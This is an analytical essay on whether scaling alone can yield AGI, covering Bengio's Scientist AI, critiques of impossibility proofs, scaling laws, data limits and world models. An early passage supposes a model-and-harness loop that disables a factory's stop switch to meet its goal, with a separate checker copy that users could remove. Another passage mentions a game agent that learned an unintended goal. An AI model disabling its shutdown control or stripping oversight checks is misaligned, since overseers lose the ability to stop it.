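Customers often want agents. Someone who needs a flight wants the system to book it, and a list of flights with the probability that each will be late only partly meets that need. Bengio and colleagues accept that the commercial pressure is enormous, citing an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion US dollars. They add that governments want military advantage and that developers have personal reasons to play down the risks.

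They reply that much of what society most wants from AI, such as medical research, depends on better explanations and predictions. Where customers insist on an agent, a company could still sell one with a Scientist AI checking its actions. Bengio and colleagues also hope that countries will more readily agree to restrict dangerous agents if they can get most of the benefits more safely. Suleyman admits that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, and he calls for coordination between companies and governments. Being safer is not enough for either proposal to succeed if rivals ignore it, which is why Aguirre wants legal limits.

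Goal-directed systems may also be better at finding things out, because they can choose their own data, experiments and calculations, as Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Suppose a laboratory is looking for the smallest effective dose of a drug among 1,024 possibilities. A system that chooses each test can start in the middle and halve the range every time, so it needs ten tests. Trying the doses in random order would take about 680 tests on average.

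Bengio and colleagues reply that a Scientist AI could choose good experiments too. It would calculate which test should reduce uncertainty most, and a person would decide whether to run it. This answers the point about choosing data, but the agent would still be faster. Waiting an hour for approval after each test adds ten hours to a search of ten tests, and the delay matters far more in work that needs thousands of quick decisions.

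The laboratory could save that time by letting a robot carry out every recommended test and report the result. Together, the model and robot would then choose actions to reach a goal, even though the model still only answered questions. A harness can pursue almost any goal this way by repeatedly querying the model for the action most likely to achieve it, carrying out that action and reporting what happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent like this, for example to build a weapon.

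The loop would bring back some of the dangers of agents. If the goal is to keep a factory running, the model might truthfully answer that the most effective action is to disable the switch that stops it. The harness would carry out that plan even though the model would have no wish to survive or to deceive anyone. Proponents can say that a person would at least have chosen the goal openly, whereas training can give an agent a goal that nobody intended. They can also have a separate copy of the Scientist AI check each plan before the harness carries it out.

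That check works only if whoever runs the harness leaves it in place. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for tight security around the model and laws on its use, as well as technical guardrails. A model that anyone could download would be much harder to protect, because its users could remove the check.

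## Attempts to prove that scale cannot suffice

Bengio and Aguirre want to restrain AGI because they think somebody could build it. Other critics argue that nobody can, at least with today's methods, however much computing power they use. A sound argument of this kind would settle the claim about scale without waiting for results. But an argument that rules out general intelligence in every physical system must contain a mistake if, as most scientists believe, the brain is a physical system that arose without a designer.

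*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts such arguments by the obstacle they allege. Producing language as well as people do might not be computation at all, might be impossible for any computer, or might take any computer too long. A language model might also be unable to represent the necessary mechanism, or unable to learn it from a feasible amount of data.

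Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, finds that many of these arguments are about learning, including LeCun's complaint that language models lack world models. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, so a network could probably represent a world model. But that theorem doesn't show that training on text would produce one.

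### A proof about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning from data cannot feasibly produce human-like or human-level AI. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

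Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it, b. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and a situation is at most n bits long. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin. If 50 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With a margin of 1/n² and situations of 100 bits, a success rate of 5.01% would be enough. The learning method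 also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this modest task is intractable, which means roughly that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps. One that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰, which would last 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Faster computers barely help, because a machine a thousand times faster can increase n by only about ten in the same time.

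Their proof shows that a fast solution to Dr. Ingenia's problem would also give a fast solution to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, given a standard assumption that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Each example in Perfect-vs-Chance pairs a string of bits with a single bit. Either some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to work out which.

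Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each single bit as a behaviour. We would run it many times and test each program it produced on fresh examples. If the best program got 60% of 10,000 fresh examples right, luck could not plausibly explain it, so a perfect program would have to exist. If the best program got only about half right, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. This procedure would quickly solve a problem that has no quick solution, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

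### What the proof leaves out

The proof fails because it replaces one set of examples with another. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, while the proof gives it strings that may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn very well from human behaviour and still be useless on such strings, just as a child who can learn any human language cannot necessarily break any cipher. In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues require the method to work whatever the source of the examples. With that requirement the proof holds, but it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known for decades.

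Because nothing in the mathematics refers to people, we can replace human behaviour with any other subject. Guerzhoy uses the task of judging whether a picture's average brightness is above or below a fixed level. The same proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is plainly false. Protein folding is a less trivial example. Predicting how a protein folds is intractable in general, but AlphaFold only has to handle the small, regular set of proteins that evolution has produced, as *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* explains.

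Van Rooij and colleagues require only that the examples come from a process that a computer could run efficiently, as human behaviour would if thinking is an efficient computation. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is still far too loose. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, is easy to compute but scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it from the output. An imaginary person who answered every remark with its hash would satisfy the restriction.

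Guerzhoy sees two difficulties with repairing the proof by pointing out that real people can also compute hashes, given paper and enough time. If the data include the working that people write down, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, nobody could predict the result, so failing to predict it would not show a lack of intelligence.

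If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would refute "scale alone" on all three readings, because it covers every learning method and any feasible amount of computing power. It would also make it hard to explain how children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution gave children brains suited to the task. That is probably right, but then engineers might also find a suitable design.

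Guerzhoy's 2026 paper takes this objection further. It argues that if a physical process on Earth produced people, and producing them was an intractable problem, then either such problems have fast solutions or something exponentially unlikely happened. That conclusion does not follow, because intractability describes how the effort grows as a problem gets larger, and evolution needed to succeed at only one size, with billions of years to do it. But engineers also need to succeed at only one size, and the theorem does not establish how much effort it would take to build a mind as complex as ours.

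Even a repaired proof would concern only whether a system behaves like a person. A chess program that finds a winning move no person would consider fails Dr. Ingenia's test on that move, even though it plays better than a person. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether a system outperforms people at valuable work, which doesn't require it to make the same choices.

Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case against the claim that AGI is inevitable. Nobody has proved that learning from data will succeed, and Guerzhoy says he hasn't either. But van Rooij and colleagues also call existing AI systems "decoys", and write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not "testing it critically enough". Without the theorem, that claim is a prediction about test results, and people have to run the tests to find out whether it is true.

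### Errors that multiply

LeCun's best-known argument is aimed more narrowly at language models, which are autoregressive. They produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the ones before. In posts copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he pictures the correct answers as a branching tree and lets e be the probability that any given token leaves it. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

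(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. Better training might reduce e to 0.001, which would raise the chance for 1,000 tokens to 37%, but an answer of 10,000 tokens would still almost never be correct. LeCun concludes that training can reduce the problem but never remove it, and that a solution requires models that are not autoregressive. He was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

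The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) accepts in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but it applies to real systems only if they satisfy its assumptions. The formula gives every token the same risk of error, whatever came before it, and allows no recovery from a mistake. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

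*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the risk is concentrated in a few key tokens, because grammar and context largely determine the rest. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 20 key tokens with a 1% risk each, and the other 980 carry a risk of 0.001% each. The answer is then correct about 81% of the time, which is much better than if every token carried a 1% risk. But if longer answers have the same proportion of key tokens, the chance of success still declines exponentially, and for 50,000 tokens it is about 0.003%. LeCun's conclusion fails only if the number of key tokens grows much more slowly than the answer, or if the risk falls as the model generates more tokens. For example, if the risk is 1% at the first token, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third and so on, the chance of success stays above 98% at any length.

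Errors can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which this happens because past mistakes remain in the text. With a baseline error risk of 1% per step and a small effect from earlier mistakes, the risk could reach 2.7% by the hundredth step. The equation has not been fitted to data, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that dropping the assumption that errors are independent can strengthen LeCun's case as well as weaken it.

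Some theorems also describe how errors grow with length, though for much simpler models. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained model's statistical error over whole sequences with that of the best model of the same kind. Standard training can multiply this error by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. Jiang and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that limits the factor to roughly the square root of the length, which is 100 for a sequence of 10,000 steps. With unlimited computing power, the factor need not grow at all. Length can therefore amplify error in these models, but the growth is far from exponential.

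### What checking changes

The most important assumption is that mistakes are permanent. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) defends LeCun's worry by arguing that a model cannot take back a token it has produced, so an early error may spread through everything that follows. But a model can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. If we count the corrected answer as correct, the model never left LeCun's tree of correct answers. The formula still holds, but e is then the probability of a mistake that the model never repairs, which depends partly on how well it checks its work.

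Checking can also make answers worse. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) separates the rate at which revision corrects wrong answers from the rate at which it spoils right ones. Suppose each revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts with 50% of its answers right improves to 57.5% after one revision, but a model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%. If these rates stay the same, repeated revision moves both models towards 80%, so it would neither make them perfect nor drive their accuracy towards zero.

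An independent checker helps much more. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika, LeCun notes that computers can run programs and check mathematical proofs. If a model writes a 1,000-step proof with a 1% risk of error at each step, a single unchecked attempt succeeds about 0.004% of the time. If the proof is instead divided into ten equal parts, with a reliable checker testing each part and the model allowed up to ten independent attempts at each, each part succeeds about 99% of the time and the whole proof about 90% of the time. The model writes at most ten times as many steps. In a task like GPT-6 Astra's computer-checkable version of the Navier–Stokes proof, the checker rejects the result if even one step is invalid.

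The calculation holds only if a checker can judge parts of an answer and the model does not make the same mistake every time. Legal advice and business plans have no equivalent of a proof checker.

LeCun's argument therefore applies mainly to the two narrower readings of "scale alone". More parameters and more pre-training may reduce e, but they don't change the formula. More inference compute can change it, because it allows second attempts and checks. LeCun told Manyika that a system that generates many candidates and uses a separate network to pick the best is no longer a "pure" language model. This distinction protects his claim but narrows it, since a company can build such a system around the model it already has.

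The same formula would apply to people if they could not correct themselves. A mathematician who made one permanent mistake in every hundred steps would almost never finish a long proof. Mathematicians succeed because they reread their work and show it to colleagues. LeCun does not extend his conclusion to all machines, and he told Manyika there was "no question" in his mind that they will one day match human intelligence in every domain.

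### Uses that nobody listed

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make the more sweeping argument, in their 2022 paper *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, that no algorithm can achieve AGI. An organism has to keep itself alive, so some things around it matter to it and others don't. It survives partly by noticing what it can do with them. Kauffman's favourite example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, because new ones depend on who has the screwdriver and what they need. Roli and his colleagues argue that an algorithm works within possibilities its designers have defined, so it cannot find new uses as organisms do.

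The conclusion doesn't follow just because a complete list is impossible. Nobody can list every English sentence, yet language models write new ones. A fixed set of basic moves also allows new uses. A robot that can only send currents to its motors might still wedge a door with a screwdriver, just as people do with muscles that can only contract and relax.

Roli and his colleagues could answer that the robot must also recognise that a wedged door is useful, and that usefulness comes from an organism's own needs. This is a better argument, but it concerns where goals come from. Someone who asks a robot to keep the door shut has given it a reason to look for a wedge. Most definitions of AGI don't require a system to have needs of its own, and Bengio would rather build one that has none.

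If the argument succeeds, no program can have general intelligence, which rules out all three readings of "scale alone". The argument would apply to people too unless organisms do something that no algorithm could. Roli and his colleagues think they do, because living things continually build and maintain themselves. But that difference in how cells and computers work does not show that cells can achieve anything computers cannot.

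### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that human skill does not consist of following rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart wrote that a learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine, the hill and the traffic without consulting any rule. Dreyfus argued that adding more rules doesn't solve the problem, because a program would need further rules to decide which were relevant, and so on without end.

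This was a powerful objection to programs built from hand-written rules. It has much less force against neural networks, which follow rules of arithmetic but learn to drive or translate from examples, much as Dreyfus thought people acquire skill. In the 1990s he accepted that networks avoided part of his criticism, but he then argued that a network would generalise from examples as we do only if it shared something like our bodies, needs and interests. Langosco's game-playing program, which ran to the end of the level instead of reaching the coin, illustrates his point. Its training examples fitted both goals, and it learned the one that a person would probably not have inferred.

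In this later form, the argument applies most directly to pre-training with text. On this account, people avoid the problem because having bodies and acting in the world gives them a sense of relevance, which more text might never give a model. The argument is weaker against systems that learn by acting. But a system that generalises differently from people does not always generalise worse, and Dreyfus did not prove that a system without a human body must generalise badly.

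In a related argument about relevance, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that when people learn something new, almost any of their other beliefs might need revising, and that checking them all is intractable. But Guerzhoy notes that Fodor does not claim people always solve this problem exactly. People forget appointments and overlook obvious consequences, so a machine might also get by with a good approximation.

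### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that AGI is mathematically impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), they restate the argument of their 2022 book. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. Because mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes, and computers can only run mathematical models, they conclude that no computer can reproduce what the whole system does.

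The formal part of their argument uses ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. On each coin toss, heads multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The gamblers' average wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail turn $100 into $90, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. Someone who knew only the average would misjudge what was likely to happen to any one gambler.

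Machine learning usually assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic, so this assumption always fails, and good results in training provide "no guarantee" of good results later. That may be true, but it does not prove that later results will be bad. The coin game also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, since two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example does not carry over to real complex systems. But then something other than non-ergodicity must explain why nobody can model those systems well enough.

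Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they answer the common argument that AGI is possible because the brain is a physical system, which a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate. They reply that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the brain's surroundings, which nobody could measure. A simulation that is possible in principle may therefore not be feasible. However, the leading companies are not trying to copy a brain particle by particle, and AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player without a model of how people play Go.

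Landgrebe and Smith's argument applies to all computation, so it would rule out all three readings of "scale alone". They exempt people by saying that the brain can respond appropriately to non-ergodic events "without any preparation". But they also say they are strict materialists, so on their own account a physical system can cope with an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of it. They need a further reason why a computer would need such a model when a brain does not.

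Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the tests that companies use to show progress. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems from a popular programming test, all of which one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The grading for some problems rejected programs that worked. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. Faulty grading makes scores too low and memorisation makes them too high, so the audit is a good reason to distrust the test but not to assume that the models are worse than they seem. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed tests do not prove their thesis.

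Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests that are continually renewed and kept out of training, because machines "will not be able to cope with" sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this claim about unseen sequences is wrong, since a model that writes out its working can add pairs of 20-digit numbers it has never seen. GPT-6 Astra's results in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also count against the prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that those games have fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a career, but they do not specify how open-ended an environment must be for every machine to fail in it.

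## Diminishing returns and the abilities said to be missing

Critics can argue that scale alone is not enough without proving that anything is impossible. Some point out that each improvement takes far more resources than the last. Others name an ability that they think current systems lack and more computing power will not supply.

### The scaling formula

To find the best balance between model size and text, a DeepMind team trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's error at the end of pre-training:

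L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that remains however large the model and its training text become. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third as the training text gets longer.

The team's constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published graph and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded its answers too heavily. The paper's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. With corrected constants, the formula is:

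L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The team advised developers who double the parameters to double the training text too, keeping about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) retested this advice and confirmed it.

The team followed the advice when it built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The corrected formula gives these errors for Chinchilla and for some larger models:

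| Model | Training computation | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters, same text | 10 times | 1.929 |
| Ten times the parameters and ten times the text | 100 times | 1.886 |
| Unlimited parameters, same text | Unlimited | 1.892 |

Multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the parameter term by 55%, from about 0.081 to 0.037, but leaves the other two unchanged, so the total error falls by only 2%. Even an infinitely large model trained on the text used to train Chinchilla would do slightly worse than one with ten times the parameters and ten times the text. This is a strong argument against the narrowest reading of "scale alone", in which companies would add only parameters.

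The meaning of the floor is less clear. An error of 1.974 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric average), and the floor corresponds to about 16%. Much of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of text itself, since nobody can be sure what follows "My sister's name is". The floor also applies only to one kind of model and one collection of text, so a better design might have a lower one.

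Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", because reducing a model's error takes very large increases in computing power. In OpenAI's early scaling experiments, halving the error from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much computing power. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

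In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) argues roughly that companies could keep the cost of another 70-fold increase in computation level only by doubling their efficiency about six times. Lu separates the computation a formula requires from the hardware and energy needed to carry it out. Ord cites estimates that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to about a third each year. He notes that this large reduction doesn't change the shape of the curve.

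A small gain in accuracy can still be worth a lot of money. Because small errors compound over a long task, a slightly more accurate model may finish tasks that its predecessor always failed. Ord accepts that the value of AI may grow much faster than its measured quality. Diminishing returns therefore show that scaling is expensive, but not that it will fail to produce AGI.

### Whether pre-training has levelled off

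In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training error of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as support for his view that pre-training has not levelled off.

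The figures are evidence against a plateau, at least for predicting code. They do not refute the scaling formula, because they show how error fell over time, not how much computing power each fall required. If OpenAI found better training methods, the error could fall faster even while each extra chip helped less. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly suggests that greater efficiency, more than extra computing power, seems to explain much of the recent acceleration in AI research. Such improvements would be evidence that today's general approach works, but not that scale alone is enough.

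### Why lower error need not bring a given ability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He wants developers to use perplexity, which is another way of expressing the same prediction error, as a shared measure of progress.

But the error is an average over every token, and a valuable ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in a million depends on understanding how two drugs interact. Raising the probability of the right token from 10% to 90% in those cases would lower the average error by about 0.000002. If a formatting habit affects one token in a hundred, raising the probability of the right token from 50% to 80% would lower the error by about 0.005, over 2,000 times as much. Nobody could tell from the average which of the two the model had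 learned.

Ability can also improve while pre-training error stays the same. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly equal pre-training errors but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that could never write the letter Z, which would have an infinite error on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They also think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

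Critics of scaling cannot infer from a flat error curve that ability has stopped growing, and supporters cannot treat a falling curve as a guarantee that a model will gain the particular ability it lacks.

### How much text and computing power remain

The research group Epoch AI estimated that public text written by people could supply about 300 trillion tokens good enough for training, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *Will we run out of data?*). The figure allows for using good text more than once. The group expected developers to exhaust this supply between 2026 and 2032, depending partly on how much text each model gets per parameter. Companies often train smaller models on extra text because smaller models are cheaper to run, which uses up the supply sooner.

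They had earlier forecast that good text would run out by 2024. They revised this after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better than books and papers, and that a model could be trained on the same text several times with little harm. The limit depends on technique as well as on how much people have written.

By the corrected formula, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have a data term of only about 0.011, so more text could hardly reduce its error. This extrapolates the formula to 600 times as much text as it was fitted to, and the missing abilities could depend on that small remaining reduction. Still, the result suggests that more text of the same kind would do little to supply whatever such a model lacked.

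Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 300 trillion tokens would suffice for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations if developers kept to the best balance of model size and text. That is about 53 times the computation used for GPT-6 Astra, which at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations is the highest estimate for any model, according to Our World in Data. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate it would reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations around the middle of 2029. Larger models could then keep improving for a while with the same text. Villalobos and colleagues expected continued progress after 2030 to require something new, such as artificial data, other kinds of data or methods that learn more from each example, and they thought developers would probably succeed.

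The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grew 4.3-fold a year and supply only 2.5-fold, the share of the world's chips that one run needed would rise by about 70% a year, which cannot last. Training also competes for chips with customers' use of trained models, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens from those models is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

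Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's building plans that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint to stop the growth of AI compute. Scaling can probably continue for some years, but perhaps more slowly than in the past.

### What brains show about size

An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, which complicates the argument of those who cite the human brain as evidence that intelligence comes from size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted the elephant's neurons in 2014 and found about 98% in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The cerebral cortex, which we rely on for language and planning, has about 5.6 billion neurons in the elephant and 16 billion in people.

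Another team estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice as many as humans, so counting cortical neurons does not settle the matter either.

The number of neurons is a poor guide partly because neurons differ so much in how they connect. Most neurons in the cerebellum have about four inputs each, while a cortical neuron typically has thousands. Two brains with the same number of connections can also differ in how those connections are arranged.

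The same distinctions apply to artificial networks. If 1,000 units each send a signal to 1,000 others, there are a million weights, but the same number of units has only 10,000 weights if each sends a signal to ten others. Parameters correspond to connections, so the elephant's neuron count is weak evidence of what a model with more parameters could do.

The elephant shows that a large brain is not enough if its arrangement is wrong for the task, but not that enlarging a suitable arrangement will fail. Gwern's comparison was with other primates, whose brains are built much like ours, and among them size seems to matter. Comparing what species achieve is also misleading, because people inherit language, schools and libraries, and a person who grew up without any of these would not invent calculus either.

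In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, offers the human brain as proof that an undiscovered and fairly simple "core of intelligence" is possible. He expects it to need "frighteningly little training compute". The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to list the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so we must inherit something closer to a way of learning than to a store of knowledge. This counts against the objection that evolution did the compute-heavy training in advance. A better method is therefore plausible, but the brain example doesn't show how hard it will be to find or whether AGI requires it.

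### LeCun's data argument

Yann LeCun repeated his own comparison between models and people in an interview reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which he describes as almost all public text. At about three bytes each, the tokens come to roughly 100 terabytes, which a person would need thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time the optic nerves have carried about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, also about 100 terabytes in total.

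LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He thinks text covers only a narrow and abstract part of what people know, so a model trained on it lacks a solid sense of physics, cause and space.

His arithmetic is right, but a byte of vision and a byte of text do not carry the same amount of information. A child who stares at the ceiling for a minute receives 120 megabytes, almost all of it repetition. Writers leave out most of what their readers would take for granted. Villalobos and colleagues treat one second of video as equivalent to about 30 tokens of text. At that rate, the child's 16,000 hours equal 1.7 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model. Their figure is only a rough assumption, but it shows how much the result depends on the rate used to convert video into tokens.

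LeCun could reply that repetition is useful. A child learns that objects persist because the cup is still there a second later, and people rarely write that down. This is a better argument than the byte count because it concerns what the data contains. But people born blind also come to understand objects and space by touching things and moving around, without any of the 100 terabytes of visual data. This suggests that acting may matter more than the volume of data.

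The argument also applies only to text. A company could easily make up for a shortage of data by collecting 100 terabytes of video, but LeCun argues, more fundamentally, that machines need a different way to learn from what they see.

### World models

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that language turned out to be easy for machines and the physical world hard. He thinks that predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics, but that most events in the world are much less predictable than text.

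Suppose a video shows a ball rolling towards a post, and the ball is equally likely to bounce left or right. If a model has to predict every pixel and is scored by squared error, its best prediction is a faint ball on both sides. It also has to predict the position of every leaf in the background, although the leaves don't affect the ball.

LeCun instead proposes predicting in an abstract space. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers that describes the scene in less detail. A predictor takes this list and a proposed action, and estimates the list that will describe the scene afterwards. Training compares this estimate with the encoder's description of what happened. To plan, the system runs many sequences of actions through the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

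This method fails if the encoder describes every scene as a row of zeros, because the predictor is then always right and the system has learned nothing. Training therefore needs an extra condition that makes the descriptions of different scenes differ. The encoder also has to discard detail before anyone knows which task the system will face. It might ignore a thin patch of ice on a road because ice hardly changes most images.

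While LeCun was at Meta, he and his colleagues built a system of this kind called V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from less than 62 hours of robot video, and could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. This is good evidence that prediction in an abstract space can guide action. Yet the system was far less capable than a four-year-old, despite having seen more than 60 times as many hours, so the child's advantage did not come from more viewing.

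LeCun left to develop the idea at AMI Labs, which Dina reports has raised $1 billion in its first round. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study, posted on 29 October 2026, in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say that a small model with well-chosen training data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If that result holds more widely, it is evidence against judging models by their size. But a better internal picture does not by itself make a system better at finishing tasks, and AMI's methods may eventually need enormous amounts of video and computing power too. In that case LeCun would be right about language models, but scale would still be essential.

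Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models cannot make the creative leaps of a human genius, according to IT之家. He says an AI should be able to run simulations with a virtual body, so that it develops physical intuition before it derives a formula.

### Learning from experience and from few examples

Richard Sutton objects that language models do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. A system that only watches might notice that people often carry umbrellas when it rains, without learning whether umbrellas bring rain. It could find out that they don't by handing out umbrellas on a dry day. Watching more video might never settle such questions, because the video would show only what other people chose to do. Sutton's Oak Lab is trying to build an agent that runs its own experiments of this kind.

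Reinforcement learning already gives language models some experience, but engineers choose the tasks and the rewards, and the learning normally ends before customers use the model.

Ilya Sutskever, who once thought the missing ingredient was conviction, now thinks the basic problem is that models generalise far worse than people. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

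Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expected the second student to have the better career, and said that models resemble the first, only more so. Companies design training tasks with the public tests in mind. He thought this might explain why a model could excel at those tests but still introduce a new bug when asked to fix one.

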